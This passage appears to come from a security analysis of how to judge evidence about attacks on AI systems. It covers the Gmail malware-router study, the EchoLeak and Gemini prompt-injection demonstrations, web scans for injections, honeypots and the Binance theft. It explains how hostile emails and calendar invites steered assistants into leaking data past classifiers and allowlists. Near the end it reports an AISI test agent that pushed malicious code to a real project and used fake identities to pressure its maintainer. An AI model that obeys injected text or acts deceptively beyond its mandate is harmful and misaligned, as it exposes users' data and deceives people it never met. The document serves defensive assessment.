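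Neither group concludes that there is little reason to deal with the problem. Apruzzese and colleagues call the research they criticize significant and ask for more realistic threat models. Raff and colleagues expressly reject that conclusion, although their cost model leads them to advise most companies against hardened models.

### Replies to the argument

Researchers often answer that a defence should not depend on secrecy. If a system is safe only because outsiders lack a copy of the model, one leak can remove the protection. The facial recognition service in the table exposed its code and training data through a badly configured web service. This reply weakens the premise about cost, because white-box attacks become much cheaper after a leak. But a leak may still be unlikely, and an intruder who could steal a model might have easier ways to do damage.

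The same reasoning explains why researchers still study attackers with unrealistic powers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) gives the attacker complete knowledge of an intrusion detection model and direct control over its measurements, which the researchers call highly unrealistic. They tested about 2,200 configurations and found that a small network resisted attack better than deeper ones trained on adversarial examples. They argue that a design that survives this attacker should do even better in realistic settings.

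An attacker with full knowledge but only three methods is not necessarily the worst case. All three attacks in the study use gradients, and elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of the small network's resistance to a component that obscures gradients. They also regard random changes to traffic, which need no gradients, as the most practical attacks, so the study provides little evidence about the attacker they consider most likely.

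Another reply is that attack costs fall. The three attacks in that study came from a ready-made software library, so attackers can use them without being able to invent them. How much this helps attackers depends on what was holding them back. If the head of AI at Sophos is right that engineering is the main expense, a free library helps little, and cheaper software development would help much more.

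Attackers also adapt, and Raff and colleagues expect that if a company improves only its conventional security, an attack on the model will eventually become the easiest way in. The premise about simple means, even if true today, may therefore be false in a few years, partly because the company acted on it. They think the risk is highest for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. This reply is plausible, but it is a forecast, so it gives most companies much more reason to reconsider the question regularly than to pay for expensive defences now.

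Some laboratory methods have worked on production systems, as in the Cylance and Proofpoint cases. A more recent study of Gmail is detailed enough to test both sides of the dispute.

### A test case: malware detection in Gmail

Gmail scans attachments for malware in stages, because running its most thorough scanners on every file would be slow and expensive. A model called Magika identifies a file's type and helps route it to a specialized scanner, such as one for PDFs. A file that Magika misidentifies may go to the wrong scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind investigated whether small changes to a file could cause this error. They had Gmail's permission and sent malware only to their own accounts.

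Google had released Magika as open-source software, and the production version in Gmail used exactly the same parameters. Researchers suspected this and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and observing what happened. Anyone could therefore have studied the complete model and practiced a white-box attack without limit on a private copy. A practitioner might have missed this possibility because Gmail users cannot see Magika at work.

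When the altered files did not have to remain usable, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90 percent of them. When the researchers required files in seven common formats to stay valid, they needed 13 bytes to reach 90 percent and more to reach 100 percent.

These rates apply to Magika alone. For Gmail as a whole, Nasr and colleagues report a single proof of concept, in which one malicious PDF reached a second account they controlled. The file also had to get past other checks, and it lacked its usual extension, which could make a recipient less likely to open it. The team did not confirm that altered files outside this demonstration remained harmful. The study shows that the full attack was possible under particular conditions, but it gives no success rate for that attack, so the 90 percent figure cannot be taken as the share of altered malware that would have passed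 through Gmail.

Google changed the production system in response. Retraining the model and keeping the new version private would have given only limited protection. Against such a model, an attack that changed ten bytes and relied on one substitute succeeded 35 percent of the time, and attackers could regain much of the lost effectiveness by training more substitutes. The version that Google deployed transforms each file with a secret key before the model reads it. In tests, an attacker with large computing resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues state that none of the attacks in their paper still works on the deployed system, though someone with full access to the new model and its key could still defeat it.

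The sceptics' argument holds only in part. They assume that outsiders lack full access, which was false for this system, and a survey average would not have revealed that. Nasr and colleagues agree that adversarial attacks are rarely the easiest method, but they present Gmail as an exception because fooling the router took little work, while disguising malware from a specialized scanner takes a lot. However, they did not measure the effort either method requires. They count the bytes an attacker must change, and they concede that this figure does not fully capture real effort. They also do not report that any criminal had tried the attack. The claim that simple methods took less effort against Gmail remains untested.

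Google's solution depends on a small secret, and the tests assumed that the attacker knew the rest of the design. Encryption works the same way, and this approach is much easier to defend than hoping that nobody will work out which model a company uses. The study also shows that a laboratory method can transfer to a production system when the conditions match, but it cannot show how often they do, because the researchers chose a system they had reason to expect would match.

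### What changes for a language-model assistant

The mail assistant meets the five conditions differently from an intrusion detector or a malware scanner. An outsider fully controls the relevant input, an email. If the provider rents the same model to the public, the outsider can also practise on it in private, with the number of queries limited mainly by money. The company's instructions to the model, its mail filter and its file permissions are harder to discover, and a failed email may produce no response.

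The argument that criminals prefer simple means also has a different effect here. Its evidence concerns attacks that require specialized calculation, but a person can write a prompt injection by hand, so hand-written injections are among those simple means. The habits of phishers in 2022 are a reason to doubt that criminals will send the assistant text optimized with gradients, but not that they will send it misleading emails.

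A laboratory result on the same rented model, with similar tools connected, would therefore carry over better than most of the results Grosse and colleagues examined. It would still leave out the company's own safeguards, which are the part of the system most likely to make the laboratory's success rate wrong for this assistant. The team can measure their effect only by testing the assistant with all of them switched on.

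## What an attack demonstrated on a production system proves

A successful attack on a live product shows that the attack works with the vendor's own filters and permissions in place, which a laboratory test may not include. One success proves that the attack was possible on that system, with that access, at that time. If a vendor has said that its assistant cannot leak files to outsiders, a single leaked file proves the vendor wrong, even if many earlier attempts failed.

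A single success still gives almost no idea of the success rate, and a video of an attack that works once in a hundred tries can look the same as a video of one that never fails. With 95 percent confidence, one success in one planned attempt rules out only success rates below 5 percent, while ten successes in ten planned, independent attempts rule out rates below about 74 percent. If nobody counted the attempts, any rate above zero remains possible.

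A demonstration is also weak evidence that criminals will use the attack. Researchers gain reputation, and sometimes a reward, from new and clever attacks, while criminals gain only from what an attack yields. Success on one configuration also does not prove that the attack will work on another, even when two customers use the same product.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a commercial product that closely resembles the mail assistant. It answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a way to make it leak that material and named the flaw EchoLeak.

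*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own report, describes an attack on Copilot in which the attacker only had to email an employee and needed no account at the target organization. When Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could send anything in the model's context, including the chat history and internal files it had fetched, to a server the attacker controlled. The attack got past four safeguards, including a classifier meant to catch prompt injections and a list restricting where the browser could send requests.

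Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, but the employee still had to use Copilot. The threat model in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explicitly assumes a victim who at least occasionally asks Copilot for help. A news report, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), instead describes Copilot scanning mail in the background, which would expose people who never ask it anything. Ravia's account is closer to the source and is probably more reliable.

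Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that the team had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft made that fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711.

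Microsoft scored the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to the public record reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Both organizations assumed an easy remote attack with a serious loss of confidentiality. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and slightly compromise data integrity. The same record contains an EPSS forecast, dated 16 November 2026, of about a 7 percent chance of exploitation activity within 30 days. Microsoft had fixed the service some 18 months earlier, so the forecast has little bearing on the danger to current customers.

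Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. Its advisory reported no exploitation in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim knew of no victims, and CISA's entry in the public record lists exploitation as "none". Only Microsoft could search the records of the whole service, so these statements are not independent checks. Neither Goldman nor Ravia reports how Microsoft searched. Microsoft's admission that the flaw existed is strong evidence, since a vendor has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. Its assurance about customers is weaker because the company benefits from it, though nothing contradicts it.

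### Whether EchoLeak was a "real-world exploit"

In their paper's subtitle, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak "the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit" in a production system. "Real-world" accurately describes the target, an ordinary commercial product with its safeguards running, but not the attackers, who were researchers and reported the attack privately. Reddy and Gujral note that there was no evidence of exploitation in the wild, yet they also write that there had been "no confirmed real-world breaches" before EchoLeak, which could easily make a reader think that EchoLeak was one.

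EchoLeak was a demonstrated attack, not a realized one, and the difference matters for the attempt claim in a threat model. If the mail assistant's team records EchoLeak as a breach, it will raise its estimate of how often criminals send such emails without evidence for the increase.

The paper also does not independently confirm the attack. Reddy and Gujral state in their limitations section that they relied on public information and ran no experiments, although the text about their table of defences mentions "our tests". News articles, blog posts and database entries about EchoLeak are also based on Aim's demonstration and Microsoft's acknowledgement of it, so a threat model that cites five documents about EchoLeak still cites only one demonstration.

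### Fourteen scenarios on Gemini assistants

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked three live assistants that run on Google's Gemini models: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts and confined the physical effects to their own surroundings. They reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025.

The attacker must know the victim's email address and send an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. The victim must then ask the assistant about their mail or schedule and, in many of the demonstrations, send another ordinary message, such as a thank-you. A stranger's invitation appears in the calendar automatically only if the victim's settings allow it. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the permissive default but did not measure this. The attacks that launched other applications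 worked only on Android.

Under these conditions, the researchers made an assistant delete a calendar event, switch on a boiler, open a window and stream video of the user through Zoom. In another test, the assistant sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

Nassi and colleagues count 14 scenarios, but the paper's text describes direct results for only 11. They did not repeat the disinformation attack, because another researcher had already shown it. They argue that phishing would work the same way as their spam demonstration, which made the assistant recommend a link. The last scenario is a worm that spreads from one user's mail to the next, which they say attackers could build from the data theft demonstrated in the paper. That may be true, but a worm also has to find new victims and work again on each of them, and no result in the paper covers those steps. In the email theft,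 only the subject of an email reached the server. Their risk ratings for each scenario require further assumptions about likelihood and harm.

It is also unclear which of Google's defences the attacks defeated. Nassi and colleagues list five, including an injection classifier and a requirement that users confirm sensitive actions, and say they "were ineffective or weren't deployed" at the time. The attacks are evidence against the classifier only if it was deployed and working. If the product had no classifier, they show only that it needed some defence.

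### What Google could have meant by "theoretical"

Google asked the researchers to include its response in the paper. In the short version, Google says the work detailed "theoretical indirect prompt injection techniques". In the long version, it refers to "theoretical scenarios", but also thanks the researchers for their cooperation while it "investigated and fixed these issues".

If "theoretical" means that nobody had carried out the attacks, it is false for the 11 scenarios with results. Google's response is also evidence against that reading, because the company sped up work on its defences, extended user confirmations and reran the researchers' prompts to test the changes.

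Google may have used "theoretical" to mean that no criminal was known to have used the techniques. That meaning would fit the evidence, but it would also apply to EchoLeak and almost every other flaw that researchers find before criminals do. Google's response does not mention any search for criminal use, so it is weak support even for this claim.

On a narrower reading, the techniques were real and the scenarios built around them were hypothetical. Nobody burgled a flat after an assistant opened its window, and nobody released a worm. "Theoretical" is a fair word for those outcomes, but the short version of the response applies it to the techniques, which it describes poorly.

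Similarly, Microsoft's score for EchoLeak still marks exploit code as unproven, even though Aim had a working proof of concept and published its details. Teams would underestimate both attacks if they relied only on vendors' labels, but the phrase "real-world exploit" overstates one of the attacks.

### What a demonstration report should state

The checklist below includes the details that any test result needs, such as its date and the number of runs, plus those that matter for a demonstration on someone else's product. The last two columns apply the checklist to the two cases.

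| The report should state | Why it matters | EchoLeak | Gemini demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and date | The vendor may have changed the product since | Partly: product, month and model family, but no version | Partly: products and reporting date, but no date for each test |
| Configuration | A setting may enable or block the attack | Partly: Aim's accounts conflict | Partly: calendar settings and Android, but not which defences were running |
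| Attacker access | It determines who could carry out the attack | Yes: the ability to send an email | Yes: an email address and the ability to send or share something |
| User actions | They affect how often an attempt can succeed | Yes: a question that makes Copilot retrieve the email | Yes: a question, and often a further message |
| Attempts and successes | Without both, there is no success rate | No | No |
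| Effect achieved | The effect shown may be smaller than the effect claimed | Partly: what could leak, but not what the test took | Mostly: specific results for 11 of 14 scenarios |
| Independent reproduction | The original team may have made a mistake | No | No |
| Vendor confirmation | The vendor can inspect the system from the inside | Yes | Yes, despite the word "theoretical" |

Aim Security's two accounts of EchoLeak conflict on whether configuration could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have done so. *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page, attributes the exposure to Copilot's default configuration and adds that organizations can set Copilot to ignore external emails. The conflict is serious because, if the page is right, some customers may never have been vulnerable, and a company that wants to know whether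 it was exposed in early 2025 gets a different answer from each document.

Neither report gives the number of attempts. Ravia describes a technique that raised the chance of Copilot retrieving the hostile email, but does not give the chance before or after. The videos Nassi and colleagues recorded are good evidence that each filmed attack worked at least once. But neither report has enough data to calculate an expected loss, or to measure how much a later defence reduced the success rate.

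Attacks on a hosted service are hard to reproduce independently because researchers normally keep the details private until the vendor has fixed the flaw, and by then outsiders can no longer test the attack. Google reran the original prompts to check its new defences, but the paper does not report how often the attacks had worked before. Vendor confirmation is the practical substitute. It would be better for researchers to invite an outside witness before the fix and agree on the number of attempts in advance. That would fill two of the gaps in the table with little extra work.

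### Production demonstrations in 2026

In January 2026, the security company Miggo reported another attack on Gemini through calendar invitations. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that a hostile invitation could make Gemini write summaries of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar event, where the attacker could read them. Google had mitigated the flaw by 19 January, when SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) appeared. The attack came after Google had tested defences against the 2025 prompts and many variations of them. The 2025 demonstration no longer described a working exploit, but it was still a good warning that attackers could reach Gemini through calendar invitations.

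In April, security engineer Aonan Guan demonstrated attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies the agents as Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent. All three can run automatically on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code.

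According to Guan's own report, republished by ThreatCluster, the attack required that an outsider be able to propose a change to a project or open a discussion about it, and that the project's maintainers had given the agent credentials. The agent could then reveal those credentials on GitHub itself, so the attacker needed no outside server. Digital Today reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed the flaws. Anthropic rated its flaw critical but paid a reward of $100, while Google paid $1,337 and GitHub $500, so the size of a reward seems to be a poor guide to severity. GitHub's classification of the problem as a known architectural limitation is more informative, because it confirms the flaw and suggests that a simple update is unlikely to remove it.

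A July demonstration on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, shows why configuration belongs on the checklist. Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The company rated the flaw high by default and critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because Claude then read the data silently (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). The attack also required much more access than EchoLeak did, because the victim had to have a hostile extension installed, whereas anyone can send an email.

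### How far a result carries over to another product

Security companies often say that a flaw they found in one product affects many others. Ravia attributes EchoLeak to design flaws common to assistants that retrieve documents, and Gruss told Goldman that it could apply to other companies' agents, including Salesforce's Agentforce. Aim's EchoLeak report includes no tests of those products, and Aim sells safeguards against this type of attack.

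The software developer Simon Willison, who does not have that interest, has made a similar argument. He saw EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already found in "a dozen different products", and disputed that it deserved a new name. In a blog post, Willison (2025) argues that the danger arises wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. A team can check its own product for these features in an afternoon. A product with all three resembles Copilot in the respects that made the theft worthwhile.

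A second product's resemblance to the one attacked does not prove that the whole attack would work on it. EchoLeak worked partly because the model followed instructions in a stranger's email, and partly because particular Microsoft safeguards had gaps. The first weakness probably exists in most assistants of this design, but another product may not have the same gaps, or may have worse ones. A team applying the result to a second product therefore needs separate evidence for each part of the attack.

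*Silent Egress* (2026) skips this step. Its experiments used a small open model rather than commercial products, partly because testing those products could break the vendors' terms of service. The paper argues that the attack should carry over to commercial products because many of them mix untrusted web content with the user's own material. It adds that the results may understate the risk, because more capable models follow instructions more reliably, including an attacker's.

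Evidence on transfer between models gives that argument only limited support. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model tested, at rates from 44 to 81 percent. Attacks that had worked on weakly defended models transferred mainly to other weak ones. Similarly, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that injections that succeeded on GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 percent for those that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1.

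An attack that succeeds against a well-defended model is therefore much better evidence about other products than one that succeeds against a weak model, and results from a small open model are among the least likely to carry over. Both studies compared models rather than finished products, so their rates describe the general weakness and don't account for each vendor's filters. The studies also covered particular sets of models, and newer ones may behave differently.

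The route by which hostile text reaches a model can matter as much as the model itself. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares attacks hidden in the descriptions of an agent's tools with attacks hidden in the data those tools return. A follow-up experiment tested four models in four scenarios, five times on each route, for a total of 160 runs. The weaker route varied by model. A product that resists hostile emails may still follow a hostile tool description, and two products that share a design may be vulnerable through different routes.

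Demonstrations on several products support a general claim more strongly than an argument from design does. Guan's attack worked on agents from three vendors, so one company's mistake is unlikely to be the cause. But all three agents ran in the same GitHub environment with the same kind of credentials. Digital Today quotes the claim that the pattern extends to email agents and workplace chat bots, but the three tests do not establish this.

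In August 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of attacks on different products. Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann* that one of them, on the coding agent OpenHands, reused an attack that had worked on Anthropic's Claude Computer Use the previous October. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents involving production systems and concluded that the threat is "not merely theoretical". They report at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction.

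Collections like these show that the weakness is widespread, but not what share of products have it. Researchers seldom report on products that resisted their attacks, and Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases. Nobody can calculate a success rate, because the number of products tested is unknown.

Even so, the record is strong enough to change what a team should assume before testing. The mail assistant has all the features on Willison's list, so its team should treat the theft of files as feasible until its own tests suggest otherwise. EchoLeak also defeated a list of permitted destinations, which is the defence the company proposes. The company's list may not have the gap that EchoLeak exploited, but the team now needs to test for one before relying on the invented nine-in-ten figure for the list's effect.

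## Evidence of attacks by real adversaries

Demonstrations such as EchoLeak don't show whether criminals use the same methods. Evidence about real adversaries can, but reports often fail to distinguish between attempts, successes and harms. An attempt is an attack launched by an adversary, a success is an attempt that makes the system do what the adversary wanted, and harm is the resulting loss. For the mail assistant, a criminal's hostile email in an employee's inbox is an attempt, and a customer contract arriving on the criminal's server is a success. The harm may be a lawsuit, or there may be none if the stolen file contained nothing sensitive.

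Even a failed attempt counts as a realized attack, so a team that sees "realized" in a report still needs to find out whether the attack worked and what harm it caused.

### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | What it records best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation | Success and harm at one victim | Attacks nobody noticed, and details the victim prefers to keep private |
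| AI provider's threat report | Misuse of the provider's own models | Attackers who use other models, and what happened at the target |
| Web-scale scan | Hostile text on public pages | Private channels such as email, and whether any AI system obeyed the text |
| Decoy system (honeypot) | Attempts on one type of exposed service | Success, harm, and attackers who recognize the decoy |
| Criminal forum | Interest, and tools for sale | Whether anyone has used the tools |

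Forums can give the earliest warning of an attack, but they are weak evidence that one has happened. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to use against AI agents. Developing a tool shows intent and perhaps capability, but it is not an attempted attack.

Many provider reports describe attacks carried out with AI rather than attacks on AI systems. In a 2026 report, for example, Google describes how attackers use AI at various stages of an attack and notes that it disables the accounts of people who abuse Gemini. Such a report can change a team's view of how capable its adversaries are, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone is sending hostile emails to assistants.

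### Prompt injection on public web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) reports the most detailed measurement of indirect prompt injection on the public internet. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses and matched 27,860 passages, more than half of which were false alarms, such as tutorials that discuss the technique. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Targeted searches of two other databases, which index servers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387.

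Very few of these injections resemble the attack in the mail assistant's threat model. Nearly four in five were in a site's own content. Many were defensive: 4,093 were instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors. The largest group, with 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage. (An injection could belong to more than one group.) Only 13, on ten hosts, were meant to steal data. Nine of those were requests for a model to reveal its operator's instructions, and the other four were meant to obtain other secrets.

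The unit counted matters almost as much as the category. The 12,075 injections in Common Crawl came from only 285 hosts, and a single host could account for more than 2,000. The number of hosts is therefore a better guide to how many people are attempting injections, though still a rough one.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by asking 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. The rate reached 8 percent for small models that received the page as plain text and was 0.6 percent for closed commercial models across all formats. This was a laboratory test of injections found on real web pages. The models had no tools, and the study did not measure how often deployed agents had read the same pages and followed the injected instructions.

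Google scanned several editions of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and had people review the results. Most of the injections that remained were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to deter AI agents. A small number were aimed at data theft, and the example Google published appeared to be a website author's experiment. Google did not see significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

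The most quoted figure from this scan is a 32 percent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's monthly editions also vary between two and three billion pages, and Google did not state whether it adjusted for this. The figure is reasonable evidence that attempts are increasing, but it gives almost no indication of how common they are.

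Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that attackers were using indirect prompt injection in real attacks, and described 12 cases from its own monitoring data. One page was designed to make an AI agent send $5,000 to an attacker's account. Another, an advertisement for "military glasses", contained 24 injections meant to make an automated reviewer approve a scam.

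Unit 42 calls the glasses page the first real-world "bypass" of an AI advertisement reviewer, but also writes that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed reviewer. On that evidence, the page was an attempt rather than a bypass. The team's severity ratings need similar care because they reflect what an injection was meant to do. An instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no AI system with database access ever reads it. Unit 42 classified 14.2 percent of its detections as attempts at data destruction but did not publish the total number of detections, so readers cannot calculate how many attempts there were.

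A fourth team, at the security company Forcepoint, found injections with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took identical wording on several sites as a sign of organized tools. But shared wording may only mean that people copy one another. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of all injections, including those from people defending their own sites.

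The scans show that people are attempting indirect prompt injection, in some cases for money, but not that anyone has stolen from a deployed assistant.

### What decoys record

A honeypot is a fake system with no legitimate users, put online to see who interacts with it. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four honeypots that imitated Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own computers. The honeypots received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses over 84 days, from June to September 2026.

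About 79 percent of the 290,887 requests were only for information about the service or its models. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total, while the typical address sent two or three. Some of the traffic came from companies and researchers that routinely index the whole internet. It would therefore be a mistake to report every request as an attack. Elzer and colleagues did find real attack attempts among the rest, including attempts to read password files and to install software that mines cryptocurrency. These were a small part of the traffic, but they are much better evidence of hostile intent than the total number of requests.

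Most decoys cannot show whether an attack would have succeeded. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy that answers every request from prepared text and never runs a model or any code it receives. This makes it safe to operate, but also means no prompt injection can work on it. During its first deployment, the decoy captured a program built to steal cloud credentials, which arrived from three sources. The program and the attempt were real, but one attacker may have been behind all three sources.

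Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes attacks on a security vendor's network of decoys. Attackers exploited some newly published vulnerabilities within a day, and others tried to run hacking agents on models they had hijacked. Zenity Labs presents the report as the first in a series and gives no counts, so it shows that these attacks happen but not how often. A company that leaves a model server open to the internet should take them seriously. The mail assistant is a different kind of target because attackers would reach it through employees' inboxes.

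A decoy system (a honeypot) that records no attacks is also weak evidence of safety, because careful attackers may have recognized it and stayed away. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI agent built for attacking systems correctly identified open-source honeypots 97 percent of the time when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and 19 percent of the time when it did not.

### The Binance theft and the role of AI

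On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The attack's success and harm are beyond dispute, but how much AI contributed remains uncertain.

The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted a commentator who saw the theft as the start of a wave of AI hacking. Binance did not publish its first account until four days after that article.

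*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's account. In June, an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers.

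The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. The dispute affects a threat model's claim that an adversary would attempt an attack, because a group that steals cryptocurrency for a government may have no interest in a company whose main secret is its customer contracts.

In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, lists the other steps in the attack: a poisoned software tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he says. In his view, what was new was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did.

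Segal's argument is sound, but it concerns what the attackers needed, which may differ from what they used. They may well have had a model write the recruiter's messages, and nothing in the public account rules that out. His point would still hold, because thieves have carried out fake job offer scams without AI for years. The same test should apply to the internal tool. Binance reports that the attackers used it, but that doesn't prove they needed it. With control of an engineer's computer, they might have reached the other two developers some other way.

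The public account also does not specify how the attackers used the tool. They may have typed requests into it while posing as the engineer, or they may have planted text for it to read. Only the second would be indirect prompt injection. The difference affects the choice of defence, because a filter on incoming content would not stop an intruder who is logged in as an employee.

The mail assistant's team can cite the theft as evidence that real adversaries will use a company's own AI tools once they are inside. It should not cite the theft as an actual case of an attack by hostile email. Nor should it record $6.3 billion as the harm from a hijacked assistant, because most of that loss depended on what the stolen credentials could authorize.

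### Three contested claims about attackers' use of AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Critics, including the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own records.

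The objection is that outsiders cannot verify the report, which does not show that it was wrong. Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions to Claude, so its account is good evidence of what they asked for. It was less well placed to know what happened on the victims' networks, especially since Claude, by Anthropic's own account, sometimes invented credentials or exaggerated its findings. Some critics also doubted that a model could do so much of an intrusion. Progress since then has weakened that doubt considerably, but outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's account of this campaign.

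PromptLock is a clearer case of misreading. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known ransomware powered by AI. The sample came from VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files. ESET cautioned that the program looked like a proof of concept and that it had seen no attacks, but much of the coverage treated PromptLock as criminal malware. Researchers at New York University then recognized it as their own prototype, which they had uploaded while testing it. The file was real, but its presence on VirusTotal showed only that someone had written the program, not who had written it or whether anyone had been attacked with it.

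The third claim came from a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, which examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed roughly 80 percent of them to attackers who used AI. Beaumont and another well-known researcher, Marcus Hutchins, ridiculed it. Beaumont objected that the paper claimed, without evidence, that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and MIT withdrew it. A count of 2,800 attacks doesn't show how many involved AI unless someone has established that separately, and the paper's critics found no sign that anyone had.

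These cases failed or came into question because an outsider could not check the evidence, nobody had identified the author, or nobody had observed what was being counted. A team can check for all three problems before using a report to change its estimate of attempts.

### An attack without an adversary

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what attackers could do with advanced models. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test that reached people outside the institute. Agents running on several models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the agents were far less restricted than public products.

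Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

This was not quite a demonstrated attack because, although AISI meant no harm, it had not planned the attack, and the attack failed. It was not clearly a realized attack either. The target was real and had not consented, but no person or organization wanted the malicious code in that project.

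One could classify the agent itself as the adversary. The analysis for NCC Group that recommended treating a model as a potential threat actor gives this some support, and the agent's conduct was certainly deceptive. It is less clear what the agent believed was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent described GitHub as "genuinely real" in its reasoning but treated the developers as part of the exercise. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

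Most readers would still misread the label "realized" as meaning that criminals had done this. It is better to record the incident as a failed attempt on a real target by a test agent, with no human adversary. That entry supports the claim that an agent can begin such an attack without being told to, but it is not evidence of how often criminals try.

It also provides only a rough rate. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs, and the figures imply that nine of them, about 21 percent, included an unsanctioned action. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. For both reasons, the 21 percent is not a sound estimate for Mythos 5 in ordinary use.

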